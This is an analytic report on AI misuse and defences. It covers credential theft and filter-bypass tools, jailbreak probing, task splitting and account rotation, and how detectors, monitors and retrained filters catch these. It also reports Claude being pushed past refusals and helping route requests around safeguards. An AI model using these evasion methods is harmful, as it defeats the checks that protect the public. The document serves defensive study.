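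Counting hacking techniques would not have singled out GTG-1002. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to a standard catalogue of attack techniques and gave it a risk score from 0 to 100. GTG-1002 scored 100 and used 30 techniques. The median number of techniques was 16, but several low-risk actors used more than 30. Across the accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27. The researchers say GTG-1002 stood out because its operators had linked ordinary techniques into a largely automatic operation. The risk score reflects Anthropic's assessment of the threat, the model's contribution and the impact, so it is not independent evidence of how dangerous the group was.

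Outsiders have little evidence to check Anthropic's account against. The report contains no technical indicators, such as internet addresses or file signatures, that other organisations could search for in their own systems. It names no victims, gives no start date for the campaign and does not explain how Anthropic linked the operators to the Chinese state. The website AI CERTs mentions researchers who urge caution because independent validation is limited, but it doesn't name them. Anthropic shared information privately with authorities, industry partners and some of those affected. There can be good reasons to keep victims' names private, but those reasons don't explain why the report omits technical indicators. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report lists attackers' addresses and domains for several other operations.

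### Storm-2139 and its stolen credentials

The network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 resold access to AI services, including Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft offers OpenAI's models. According to Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation*, the network's members found customers' credentials in public sources and used them to enter the services. They then altered what the services could do, bypassed the safety measures and gave buyers detailed instructions for producing forbidden content, including nonconsensual sexual images, often of celebrities.

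The weak point was partly account security, because a service checks the API key, not who is using it. Someone with a stolen key looks like an established customer and avoids any checks the provider makes on new customers. If the provider blocks the key, the customer loses access while the thief moves on to another key. Better refusal training would not solve this problem. Customers have to keep their keys out of public code and replace any that leak, and providers have to notice when someone else is using a customer's key.

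The services' filters still applied to anyone using a stolen key. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) accuses Storm-2139's main developers of building tools to bypass them. Like people who copied jailbreaks from forums, Storm-2139's customers then didn't have to find a bypass themselves. But the forum users generally tried the prompts on their own accounts and risked losing them, while Storm-2139's customers used somebody else's.

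In December 2024, Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit sued ten unidentified people. The company filed the complaint in a Virginia court and sought to seize the group's infrastructure, according to ChannelE2E's *Microsoft Continues Crackdown On Global GenAI Cybercrime Network*, which relays a CyberScoop article. In February 2025, Microsoft amended the complaint to name four alleged developers. Neowin's *Microsoft cracks down on global cybercrime network, Storm-2139, exploiting generative AI* places them in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. ChannelE2E reports two more developers in the United States.

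Microsoft reported that the complaint caused a commotion within the group, and ChannelE2E mentions a reaction from a user of a linked Discord server. Unlike account bans, legal action can reach the people and tools behind a service. But seizing the group's infrastructure does not disable keys its members have already copied, and a Virginia court may have difficulty enforcing a judgment against defendants in four other places.

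### What could have exposed each campaign

A filter that checked one request at a time had little chance of stopping GTG-1002, because each technical task looked legitimate in isolation. Many of Storm-2139's requests were probably easier to recognise. A sexual image of a real celebrity is plainly forbidden, whoever asks for it, so an image filter could in principle have caught it without any information about the user. That may be why Storm-2139 needed special tools to get past the guardrails, whereas GTG-1002 could rely on misleading claims about its purpose.

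GTG-1002's speed made its operation efficient but also easy to notice. High volume is a weaker clue when the attacker uses a stolen key, because the requests mix with those of a legitimate customer who may also send thousands. A sudden change in the content of the account's requests would be a stronger clue. In both cases the provider needs to examine more than a single exchange. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) likewise describes investigating patterns of behaviour rather than isolated interactions.

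We can't calculate how long either campaign ran before someone noticed. The ten days in Anthropic's report are the length of its investigation after detection. The dates in the Storm-2139 case mark legal steps. Microsoft sued unidentified people, then named four defendants about two months later. Anthropic could ban accounts within days because it controlled them. Microsoft's legal action took longer, but it targeted people who could otherwise have returned with new keys.

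Thieves have since used stolen AI credentials to target organisations, not only to produce forbidden images. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations using only stolen keys. The hacktivist's software rotated among the keys so that its requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. In another case, criminals stole a victim's key during a break-in and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic says that all the stolen keys came from customers' systems and that nobody had broken into its own.

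### Repeated attempts in the 2026 reports

The clearest example of systematic probing in Anthropic's 2026 report comes from a company trying to copy Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Many developers do this legitimately, but Anthropic accuses several Chinese AI companies of using fraudulent accounts to do it without permission. The companies particularly wanted Claude's detailed reasoning, which Anthropic tries to hide.

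One company, which Anthropic doesn't name in this example, sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract that reasoning. Most failed, but the company collected the techniques that worked and used them in a larger campaign. Such a search adds relatively few requests to a large campaign. The largest distillation campaign Anthropic has measured, which it attributes to Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, and 12,000 requests would be less than 0.01% of that total. The unnamed company's search is strong evidence that attackers look for a weak point and then concentrate on it, though the aim was to copy a model rather than to get dangerous instructions.

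Smaller operations also kept trying after a refusal. Anthropic describes a user, apparently linked to a Chinese police academy, who asked Claude to write a report to help suppress unrest. Claude refused, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control. In a related case, Claude complied over many sessions, and no safeguard blocked the requests.

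Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer. The safeguards worked less consistently when the developer divided the work into smaller tasks across several sessions, so the 90% refusal rate overstates how effective they were against this user. Anthropic does not give a comparable rate for the divided work, so the size of the difference is unknown.

Some attackers also returned quickly after a ban. When Anthropic closed a group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic moved to a second group. An operator who resold access to researchers in unsupported countries returned within days of a ban in May 2026. In both cases, the attackers either had replacement accounts ready or could get them easily.

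According to Anthropic, a criminal group tricked an AI vendor's testing system into revealing its keys, then tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The group wanted to reach an unreleased Claude model, and it targeted these companies because they held credentials that might lead to it. It tried more than a dozen routes to the model and failed.

### Switching models after a refusal

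The 2026 threat reports contain some direct examples of users moving from one model to another, which FAR.AI's comparison of providers did not track. Anthropic says that researchers at the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to extract cyber capabilities from Claude Fable 5 and gave up when its safeguards made the results worse. According to Anthropic, they then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

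The operator that returned after the May ban had automated this kind of choice. Its platform served biologists, including some working on a proposal to make a virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The platform sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. After the ban, the operator changed the system to send biology questions directly to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if a sensitive request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, because the operator had presented the work as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals.

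A provider's own older models can serve the same purpose. Anthropic found a researcher outside the United States who was planning experiments to adapt bird flu viruses to mammals. The researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had weaker safeguards than the company's leading models. Anthropic considers this a partial success because it judges that those models provided mainly clerical help, and far less than a stronger model could have. That reasoning holds only while the less protected models remain much less capable. A provider therefore has to reconsider an old model's safeguards if people start using it to avoid the safeguards on newer models.

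OpenAI has seen users use several models in the same operation. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes someone associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. The user also described a wider programme that relied on locally run models, especially Chinese ones. OpenAI doesn't establish that another model planned the campaign, and the people involved could have planned it themselves.

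Some operators keep using a model after it refuses a request, even when a more permissive one may be available. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably based in China, that used ChatGPT to write posts criticising American technology policy. The model refused one group's request for personal attacks on a Chinese dissident, but the group also used it for other propaganda, translation and routine office work. OpenAI could not determine why the groups chose an American model when Chinese models were available. Quality, convenience or habit may have mattered more to them than an occasional refusal.

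Google has also published a threat tracker on adversarial distillation, according to Anthropic. We cannot simply combine the companies' reports to count how often attackers switch, because each company sees mainly its own logs. Anthropic knew about the two switches involving competitors only because the people responsible also used Claude while planning or carrying them out.

### Cases that never reach a report

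Threat reports include only campaigns that a provider caught and chose to publish. Suppose 100 campaigns send a conspicuous stream of requests and another 100 work quietly. If the provider catches half of the conspicuous campaigns and one in twenty of the quiet ones, it finds 50 and 5. Even if it publishes all 55, 91% of those in its report will be conspicuous, although conspicuous campaigns make up only half of the total. Reports may therefore make repeated probing look more common among attackers than it is, while missing people who found a weak point quickly or used a working jailbreak sparingly.

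Providers' choice of which cases to publish distorts the picture further. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. OpenAI's June report instead covers campaigns about AI and trade policy, one of them connected to accounts spreading false claims about OpenAI itself. Most of the posts drew little or no attention from real users, so OpenAI evidently did not choose these cases for the harm they had done.

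The larger study of banned accounts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Guru and colleagues selected their 832 accounts because Anthropic had enough detail to classify the techniques. In that group, the share of actors rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase. Attackers who used the model heavily may also be easier to describe in detail than those who asked a few well-chosen questions.

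A systematic search of ordinary activity helps show what the selected cases leave out. Anthropic examined 30 days of use associated with institutions of states it considers adversarial and found about 35 distinct biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. The company's five published biology cases alone would give a much more alarming impression of that traffic. However, the search covered only users whom Anthropic had been able to link to those institutions.

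A model's absence from the reports is also hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious cyber operations on Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 and credits their safeguards with greatly reducing harmful use. Zhipu's switch to other models supports that explanation. However, the report covers nine months, and Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two of them. That gave attackers less time to use it and Anthropic less time to find those who did.

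## Detecting repeated probing across requests and accounts

An automated search developed by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defeated the strongest deployed classifiers, but it took a conspicuous number of queries. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and 800,000 against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Because classifiers judge one interaction at a time, AISI doubts that improving them will solve the problem on its own. It recommends "batch-level" monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions.

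AISI used accounts that were exempt from bans, and it says that repeated flags would probably have gotten a standard account banned. The result therefore shows that classifiers alone can't stop a long search, but not that an ordinary customer could have finished it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both developed mitigations for this attack, but AISI's post doesn't describe them.

### What failed attempts reveal

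A filter that judges each request separately doesn't use earlier requests as evidence of an attack. Suppose it blocks 999 versions of a forbidden request and misses the thousandth. Anyone looking at the whole series would have noticed the attack long before, because hardly any honest user has 999 requests blocked. Real searches can be much longer. The single high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's latest bounty took 198,000 queries to find.

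Even a few flags are informative if false positives are rare. Anthropic's final 2026 system refused 0.05% of queries. Take that as the false-flag rate, and suppose that an honest user sends 200 requests, each with the same independent chance of a false flag. The expected number of flags is 200 × 0.0005, or 0.1. For events this rare, the Poisson formula gives the probability of three or more flags as

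1 − e^(−0.1) × (1 + 0.1 + 0.1²/2) ≈ 0.000155,

or about 155 users in a million. A prober who triggers the classifier half the time would almost certainly collect three flags within 20 requests.

Three flags don't prove that someone is probing. If 100 users in every million are probers, a three-flag rule would catch nearly all of them, but it would also catch 155 honest users, so most of the people it caught would be honest.

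The calculation also assumes that false flags fall on honest users at random, but a biologist or a security tester asks about sensitive subjects every day, and a classifier may repeatedly flag the same kind of honest work. Suppose that one user in a thousand is a specialist with a false-flag rate of 2%. That rate is plausible, since Anthropic's 2025 classifiers blocked an additional 3.4% of harmless chemistry conversations. This user would expect four flags in 200 requests and have a 76% chance of at least three. In a million users, about 760 specialists would break the three-flag rule, five times as many as the 155 honest users in the first calculation. The provider might not notice this in its overall statistics, because the average false-flag rate would rise only from 0.05% to 0.052%.

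Comparing specialists with one another instead of with the general public would reduce the problem, but the provider first has to know which users are specialists.

### Signals of a search

The content of flagged requests can help distinguish a specialist from a prober with the same number of flags. A specialist's flags usually come from different questions, while a prober keeps asking for the same thing in slightly different ways. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, applied this idea to image classifiers. They kept a history of queries so that a defender could recognise someone searching for an image that would fool the classifier. They also introduced a kind of attack meant to evade such defences.

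*Blacklight* (2020) reports that the earlier detector caught only a small proportion of an attack's queries, which left it vulnerable to a persistent attacker with several accounts. Blacklight's detector compares queries from all accounts because, as *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) explains, its designers assumed that attackers can easily create fake accounts. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), defences such as Blacklight cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%. But *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) points out that harmless queries can also be unexpectedly similar, and that attackers who adapt can make their queries just different enough to avoid detection.

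Honest users of chat models often rephrase a question after the filter blocks it, so two or three similar requests are only weak evidence of probing, while two hundred are strong evidence.

Sudden success after many blocks is a stronger sign, especially if the user then applies the same technique to other forbidden questions. The classifier can't detect this, since a successful jailbreak is one it failed to flag. A slower model would have to review the unflagged requests that follow a run of blocks and check whether the user is still asking for the same thing.

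Payment details, devices and internet addresses can link accounts that seem unrelated. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) suggests using them because attackers find them harder to vary than user IDs, but leaves the testing to future work. Such links can be misleading, because everyone at a university may share an internet address and one company card may pay for hundreds of employees.

### How well the detectors work

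Most published tests cover a related attack, in which someone splits a forbidden task into parts that each look harmless. This leaves fewer clues than probing because no part has to trigger a flag. The tests may therefore understate how well the same detectors would catch an attacker who fails repeatedly.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested what they describe as the first such defences to work per user. Their system keeps up to 30 of a user's most suspicious prompts and has a language model judge them together. They scored it by the chance that it would rank a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Judging users instead of single prompts raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86 when the judge was Llama-3-70B, an open model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 when it was a smaller model trained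 for the task. An attacker who mixed in many harmless requests could still increase the false positives of every judge tested.

Isak and Dressman's system records what a user has obtained instead of what the user seems to want. Experts list the components of each kind of attack, and a language model reads the answers from each session to identify any components they contain. The system adds these to the user's record and flags the user once the record covers a set fraction of any attack. Repeated and harmless sessions add nothing to the record, so padding an account's activity with them is less useful to an attacker.

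In a test of 336 scenarios, this detector caught 75.0% of attacks, compared with 44.6% for one that judged each session separately. The reported scores imply that about 95% of this detector's alarms were correct, but that figure depends on the test set having roughly equal numbers of attacks and harmless users. If the split was exactly even, the detector falsely flagged about 3.6% of harmless users. At that rate, if one user in a thousand were an attacker, only about 2% of alarms would be correct. The detector also can't recognise an attack whose components nobody has listed.

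*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a third design, which looks for attacks spread across accounts. A standard monitor scores every request for suspiciousness, and the system then groups the request with others of similar meaning, whichever account sent them. Once a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the worst examples together and decides whether they belong to one campaign. About 99% of traffic doesn't need this last step and has almost no delay.

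The researchers hid hacking campaigns in simulated traffic with 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones. They counted a campaign as caught if the system refused any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times | Cross-account | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
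| 100 times | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The cross-account monitor did better than the standard one at both scales, but its false alarm rates are high. A rate of 1.47% across 27,200 harmless conversations means refusing about 400 of them. To catch 85% of campaigns at the larger scale, it had to refuse 4.30% of harmless conversations, compared with 9.01% for the standard monitor. Its advantage also narrows as harmless traffic grows, and real providers presumably have far more than a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one.

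The same study provides the most direct evidence about probing. Over two months, six red-teamers made more than 100,000 attacks on the monitor under 1,159 user IDs, and they could see how it worked and what scores it gave. Brown and colleagues were surprised to find that the monitor also helped catch ordinary jailbreak attempts. It could do this because people reused variants of the same attack even after they switched IDs. The monitor flagged requests more often as related material built up across sessions, but extra history within a single conversation soon stopped making a difference. A prober who returns to a promising technique under a new ID may therefore be easier to catch than one who tries a new technique each time.

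Detectors that look for similar requests work less well when attackers vary their wording. The red-teamers found that changing the vocabulary could split one attack across several groups, and the researchers revised the system to reduce this. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) reports that the share of attacks caught by two detectors based on language models fell by roughly half after another model reworded the sessions. Both the rewriter and the judge were Claude models, so the drop might differ with other combinations. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026), Liao, Wang and colleagues trained a small model to find past requests with the same purpose, even if they look different. It did this better than much larger general-purpose models.

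Scoring a longer history doesn't help if the individual scores contain no useful signal. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a monitor that adds up the apparent harmfulness of each turn in a conversation. The monitor flagged only 306 of 2,526 successful jailbreaks (12%) and 523 of the 3,474 other conversations (15%). The requests in the attacks were polite and looked harmless individually, so each added little to the total.

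Providers seem not to have published comparable results for their own account monitoring. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of their safeguards, lists the weights and thresholds of some classifiers as proprietary. Outsiders can learn only a little by testing. *The Violation State* (2026) describes more than 30 ChatGPT sessions that repeatedly triggered copyright refusals but led to no account warning or visibly closer scrutiny. OpenAI may still monitor accounts over longer periods, or reserve account-level action for more dangerous subjects.

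### Responses short of a ban

A high false alarm rate does less damage if the provider's first response is mild, such as slowing the account down. At a limit of 1,000 requests a day, AISI's 660,000 queries would take almost two years on one account. Few individual users would notice that limit, but businesses that send thousands of legitimate requests a day would need a higher limit.

The provider can also have a person review the account. A reviewer can usually tell a biologist's varied questions from two hundred versions of one question. But reviewers are expensive, and the 760 specialists in the earlier example would fill much of the queue unless the system also checked for similar requests.

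Stricter thresholds make the next attempt less likely to succeed, and OpenAI already refuses more requests from accounts it considers higher risk. But stricter thresholds also produce more false flags. If the provider counts those flags as further evidence, an honest user can look steadily more suspicious without changing their behavior. To avoid this, the monitor has to count only the requests that the original threshold would have flagged.

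An identity check lets an honest specialist regain full access, while a prober has to reveal their name or obtain a false one. It also excludes people who lack documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous. A ban makes more sense once a reviewer has confirmed serious misuse or the user has kept probing after milder measures.

Social networks already escalate penalties for repeated violations. According to *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025), YouTube starts with a warning, restricts posting temporarily after each strike and removes a channel after three strikes in 90 days. Facebook first limits particular features, then imposes longer bans on posting. An AI provider that copied these rules would have to count confirmed violations as strikes instead of classifier flags, or it would ban biologists whose legitimate questions trigger the classifier. It would also need to skip steps for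 the most serious subjects, because someone who wants one dangerous answer may get it before the second strike.

### Attackers with many accounts

The main objection to account-level monitoring is that attackers can spread their requests over many accounts. Suppose three new accounts each ask one harmless-looking question. The accounts may belong to three strangers or to one person who will combine the answers, and the provider's records are identical in both cases. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that no monitor can tell the two cases apart using only the requests, however accurately it interprets them.

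One study tested defences on 91 computer tasks, each of which an attacker could split into permissible requests, and 11,393 harmless requests for the same kinds of help. A defence was allowed to block at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None of the ten policies tested stopped the attacks within these limits. In the main test, the best practical method within the limits still let 97.64% of attacks succeed.

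How well monitoring works depends heavily on whether honest users return under recognisable identities. If they do, an ideal monitor can treat new accounts with more suspicion. It could stop every single-attempt attack while blocking about 0.80% of harmless requests for the same help. If honest users also arrive under new identities each time, stopping those attacks would mean blocking 17.54% of these harmless requests. Even when honest users are recognisable, 37% of attacks succeed with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

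Sun and colleagues used synthetic tasks and don't claim to measure how often such attacks happen. They also studied attackers whose individual requests are all permissible. Users who probe safeguards are easier to catch because they trigger filters, and the red-teamers in the cross-account study were detected because they reused attacks under new IDs.

The proof also assumes that attackers can get new, unlinkable identities. Sun and colleagues suggest making these harder to obtain through payment, rate limits, reputation or reliable identity links, but acknowledge that each would also make legitimate access harder. If a provider flags one in twenty of an attacker's requests and closes an account after three flags, each account lasts about 60 requests. A search of 198,000 requests then needs about 3,300 accounts. That would deter most individuals, but not an organisation like the one behind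 the nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic closed.

### Retention and privacy

Some business customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't keep their requests, so a monitor can't compare a new request with earlier ones. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 allows comparisons with requests from about the past month.

A less intrusive system might delete the text and keep only a count of flags, or a checklist like the one Isak and Dressman use. A zero-retention contract may not allow even that, depending on its terms. Without the text, a reviewer can't check whether the flags were deserved, which makes a wrongful ban more likely. The provider could instead leave the monitoring to the business customer, which knows its own users. OpenAI's guidance recommends that customers verify users' identities and involve human reviewers, but *Beyond Training*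 notes that OpenAI's platform doesn't enforce this.

Monitoring also exposes people who have done nothing wrong, and the exposure grows as a system compares more accounts and keeps their data longer. Replacing conversations with summaries of whole groups may not fully solve the problem. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, includes a summary-writing prompt with an instruction to describe sensitive topics in specific terms because monitoring requires it. Specific summaries are more likely to reveal something about a person.

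Providers can limit the harm to privacy by having software compare accounts first, showing reviewers only the accounts it escalates, and deleting the data on the rest soon after. Privacy-preserving credentials, which Sun and colleagues list among the possible defences, could in principle let users prove that they hold only one account without giving their names. None of these measures entirely removes the conflict between detection and privacy, because any reliable link between accounts also makes their owners less anonymous.

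### Wrongful bans and safe harbour for researchers

Automatic penalties are especially frustrating when users can't tell what they did wrong. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026) criticises how OpenAI enforced content rules on its image generator, DALL·E. The author's first prompt triggered a warning, and getting tens of warnings in as many minutes seemed a sure way to lose an account. Users had to guess which words had triggered the warnings. The paper argues that OpenAI imposed very broad prohibitions without justifying them.

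A provider can tell users which rule they apparently broke and have a person review appeals. More detailed explanations would help honest users but would also help probers improve their next attempt. Naming the general subject is a reasonable compromise, since probers already know what subject they asked about.

Professional safeguard testers can look like adversarial users because they probe systems in the same way, though for a different reason. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) warns that many researchers may be deterred by the risk of losing an account they also need for other work. Companies often said they supported independent research, but their documents didn't make clear which tests would break the rules. Some researchers preferred Meta's Llama models, which they could run on their own computers without risking an account. Stricter account monitoring could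 push more researchers toward such models and leave the most widely used commercial systems with less outside testing.

The paper proposes that companies promise not to sue or suspend people for good-faith safety research that follows agreed rules. Attackers could claim to be researchers after being caught, but that excuse would be less useful if researchers had to register in advance, with a university or another independent body vouching for them. Companies already make such arrangements for some official testers, as with AISI's exempt accounts, and bug bounties offer a narrower version to the people they admit.

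A company can exempt authorised researchers' accounts from bans and still monitor them. Without logs, it can't easily check for misuse later, as Anthropic found with its contractor platforms. The company also can't learn from exempt accounts whether bans would have stopped a search for jailbreaks. To test that, it would have to let some researchers work from ordinary accounts unknown to its enforcement staff, and restore any that were banned.

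## Retraining filters on newly found jailbreaks and the limits of patching

When monitoring reveals a working jailbreak, the provider can ban the account that used it, but the jailbreak still works for everyone else until the provider repairs the filter. In the usual repair cycle, someone finds the jailbreak, and the provider generates variants of it, retrains the filter on them, checks how many harmless requests the new filter blocks, and deploys it, while attackers can keep working during every step.

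### One example and a thousand imitations

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed this cycle as an alternative to building a filter that resists every attack from the start, which nobody had managed to do. They tested it on six kinds of jailbreak, including ciphers, conversations that escalate gradually and long prompts full of examples. For each kind, they took one successful jailbreak and had a language model write 1,000 imitations that kept its style but asked for something else. They then retrained an input classifier on the imitations and on harmless messages from WildChat, a public set of chat logs.

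Averaged over three target models, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by 99.6% and that of altered versions, such as ones using a different cipher, by 93.6%. The share of the original success rate that remained was sixteen times as large for the altered versions. Adding the imitations to the single examples used for retraining lowered the average success rate across both sets of attacks from 12% to about 1.3%.

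The imitations apply the same technique to new subjects, but an attacker whose jailbreak has stopped working will usually try a different technique on the same subject. The altered versions represent this kind of attacker, although the researchers had prepared them in advance. Peng and colleagues warn that people who knew how the repair system worked might design attacks to get around it.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also learn from generated examples. After Amazon's report, Anthropic retrained the Fable 5 classifier in response to a single reported technique.

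### What an attacker can do during a repair

The cycle starts only when the provider learns of the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assume that a slower check can recognise a harmful answer after the user has received it. They also hope that most people who find jailbreaks mean well and use much the same techniques as malicious users, so that reports from well-meaning users help stop the malicious ones. An attacker who keeps a technique private and uses it rarely can delay discovery for a long time.

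If one answer is enough to do serious harm, retraining the filter afterward is too late. Retraining is more useful against projects that need many answers over weeks, or when people try a jailbreak on something trivial before using it for something dangerous.

While the provider generates variants and retrains, the old filter stays in service and the attacker can keep collecting answers. Checking for false positives takes more time, but a provider that rushes the check will flag more harmless requests, as happened when the new Fable 5 classifier began flagging more routine coding. Peng and colleagues found only a small increase in refusals, but they set the blocking threshold to preserve the original refusal rate and used WildChat for both the harmless training examples and the harmless test. Security professionals, whose ordinary requests resemble attacks, might have seen a larger increase.

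Attackers can start testing a new filter as soon as it is deployed, or look for an older model or another product that the provider hasn't updated.

A simple calculation shows how much speed matters. Suppose an attacker searches without a break, needs S hours to find each new jailbreak, and can use it for R hours before the provider repairs the filter. The attacker then has a working jailbreak for a share of the time equal to

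R / (S + R).

Finding the one high-risk jailbreak against Anthropic's latest classifiers reportedly took 30 hours. If every search took that long and every repair took a week, the attacker would have a working jailbreak 85% of the time. Cutting the repair time to a day would reduce this to 44%. If each search also took 300 hours, the share would fall to 7%. Fast repairs therefore help much more when the next jailbreak is hard to find.

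### AdaptiveGuard

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tried to automate the discovery step as well. Some of the researchers worked at Transurban, a toll-road company that had built a customer-service chatbot on a language model. They first tested LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used open filter, which blocked 72% of 100 unsafe prompts in plain language. When they rewrote the same prompts using three known kinds of jailbreak, the filter blocked 50% of those in a role-play template, 20% of those embedded in program code and 12% of those in a standard text encoding.

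Their own filter is built on GPT-2, a very small language model by current standards. It converts each prompt x into a list of numbers f(x) and measures how far this lies from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt in its training data. The distance to class c is

d_c(x) = √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)],

where μ_c is the average for that class and Σ describes how much ordinary prompts vary in each direction. A prompt counts as unfamiliar if even the nearer of the two averages is further away than it is for 99% of the training prompts.

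This method recognised 95.5% of 1,050 jailbreak prompts of ten kinds. Most of the ten changed the form of a request obviously, for example by encoding it or translating it into Zulu. The ordinary training prompts were all under 100 characters long, so the filter may partly have learned to detect length. A harmful request in short, plain language could resemble these ordinary prompts enough for the filter to miss it, and the filter might also have missed Amazon's code-review technique.

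Of the prompts that the filter flagged as unfamiliar, 96.8% were jailbreaks, which implies about 33 false alarms among the 954 ordinary prompts in the test, or 3.5%. In a deployed system where one prompt in a thousand was a jailbreak, that rate would make about 97% of the alarms false. The design calls for an update after each alarm, but in the experiment Yang and colleagues updated the filter only on real jailbreaks. A deployed version that treated every alarm as an attack would be trained mostly on ordinary messages. Someone could also send strange but harmless messages to train the filter to block them.

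The updates adjust a small set of added weights and leave the rest of the filter unchanged. The researchers gave the filter one jailbreak at a time and tested it on 50 others of the same kind. The filter reached its best result after a median of two updates, compared with four for LlamaGuard, although the two slowest kinds took 38 and 44. It learned role-play templates easily but took longer to learn text encoding and Zulu translation. Each update took 0.6 seconds, so retraining is unlikely to be the slow part of the patching cycle. The test did not include attackers who responded to the updates.

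What the filter lost on ordinary prompts is harder to judge. Yang and colleagues report an F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of blocked prompts that are unsafe and R is the share of unsafe prompts that the filter blocks. AdaptiveGuard scored about 85% after the updates and varied by no more than 0.4 points along the way, while LlamaGuard-8B scored 80%. But 640 of the 954 ordinary prompts were unsafe, so a filter that blocked every prompt would also score about 80% by this formula. When the researchers retrained all of AdaptiveGuard's weights instead of the small added set, it blocked every jailbreak and scored 80%, almost exactly what a filter that blocked everything would achieve. A score of 85% is compatible with blocking anywhere from none to about 220 of the 314 harmless prompts. The paper therefore shows that AdaptiveGuard's score stayed stable, but not how many harmless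 requests it blocked.

The researchers also updated one filter on all ten kinds of jailbreak in sequence, and it blocked 100% of each. According to the paper, this shows that the filter could still block earlier kinds after later updates. However, the researchers describe testing it on each kind after the updates for that kind. That would not show whether later updates had weakened it against earlier kinds.

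### When real traffic differs from the training data

A filter can also fail without a new jailbreak if real requests differ from its training examples in length or format. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied this at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes, which read a model's internal activations, to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Most of the training examples were short, but the tests included prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. The table gives the share of attacks that each detector missed.

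| Kind of attack | Simple averaging probe | Attention probe | Probe the team selected | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations of several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests that a model had disguised | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

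The averaging probe scores every token and takes the mean. If 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt each score 1 and the rest score 0, the mean is about 0.0001, so the harmful passage barely affects the result. The attention probe gives more weight to suspicious tokens, but it still averages over the whole prompt. The selected probe takes a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and uses the highest result, so surrounding text can't dilute a harmful passage.

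A very long prompt also contains many more passages that might cause a false alarm. One design that relied on the individual tokens with the highest scores missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, compared with 1.2% for the selected probe.

The team could instead have trained an attention probe on long prompts, which also worked but made training 22 times as expensive. A filter that costs less to retrain can be patched more often. The selected probe still missed a quarter of multi-turn attacks, even though its training data included multi-turn conversations.

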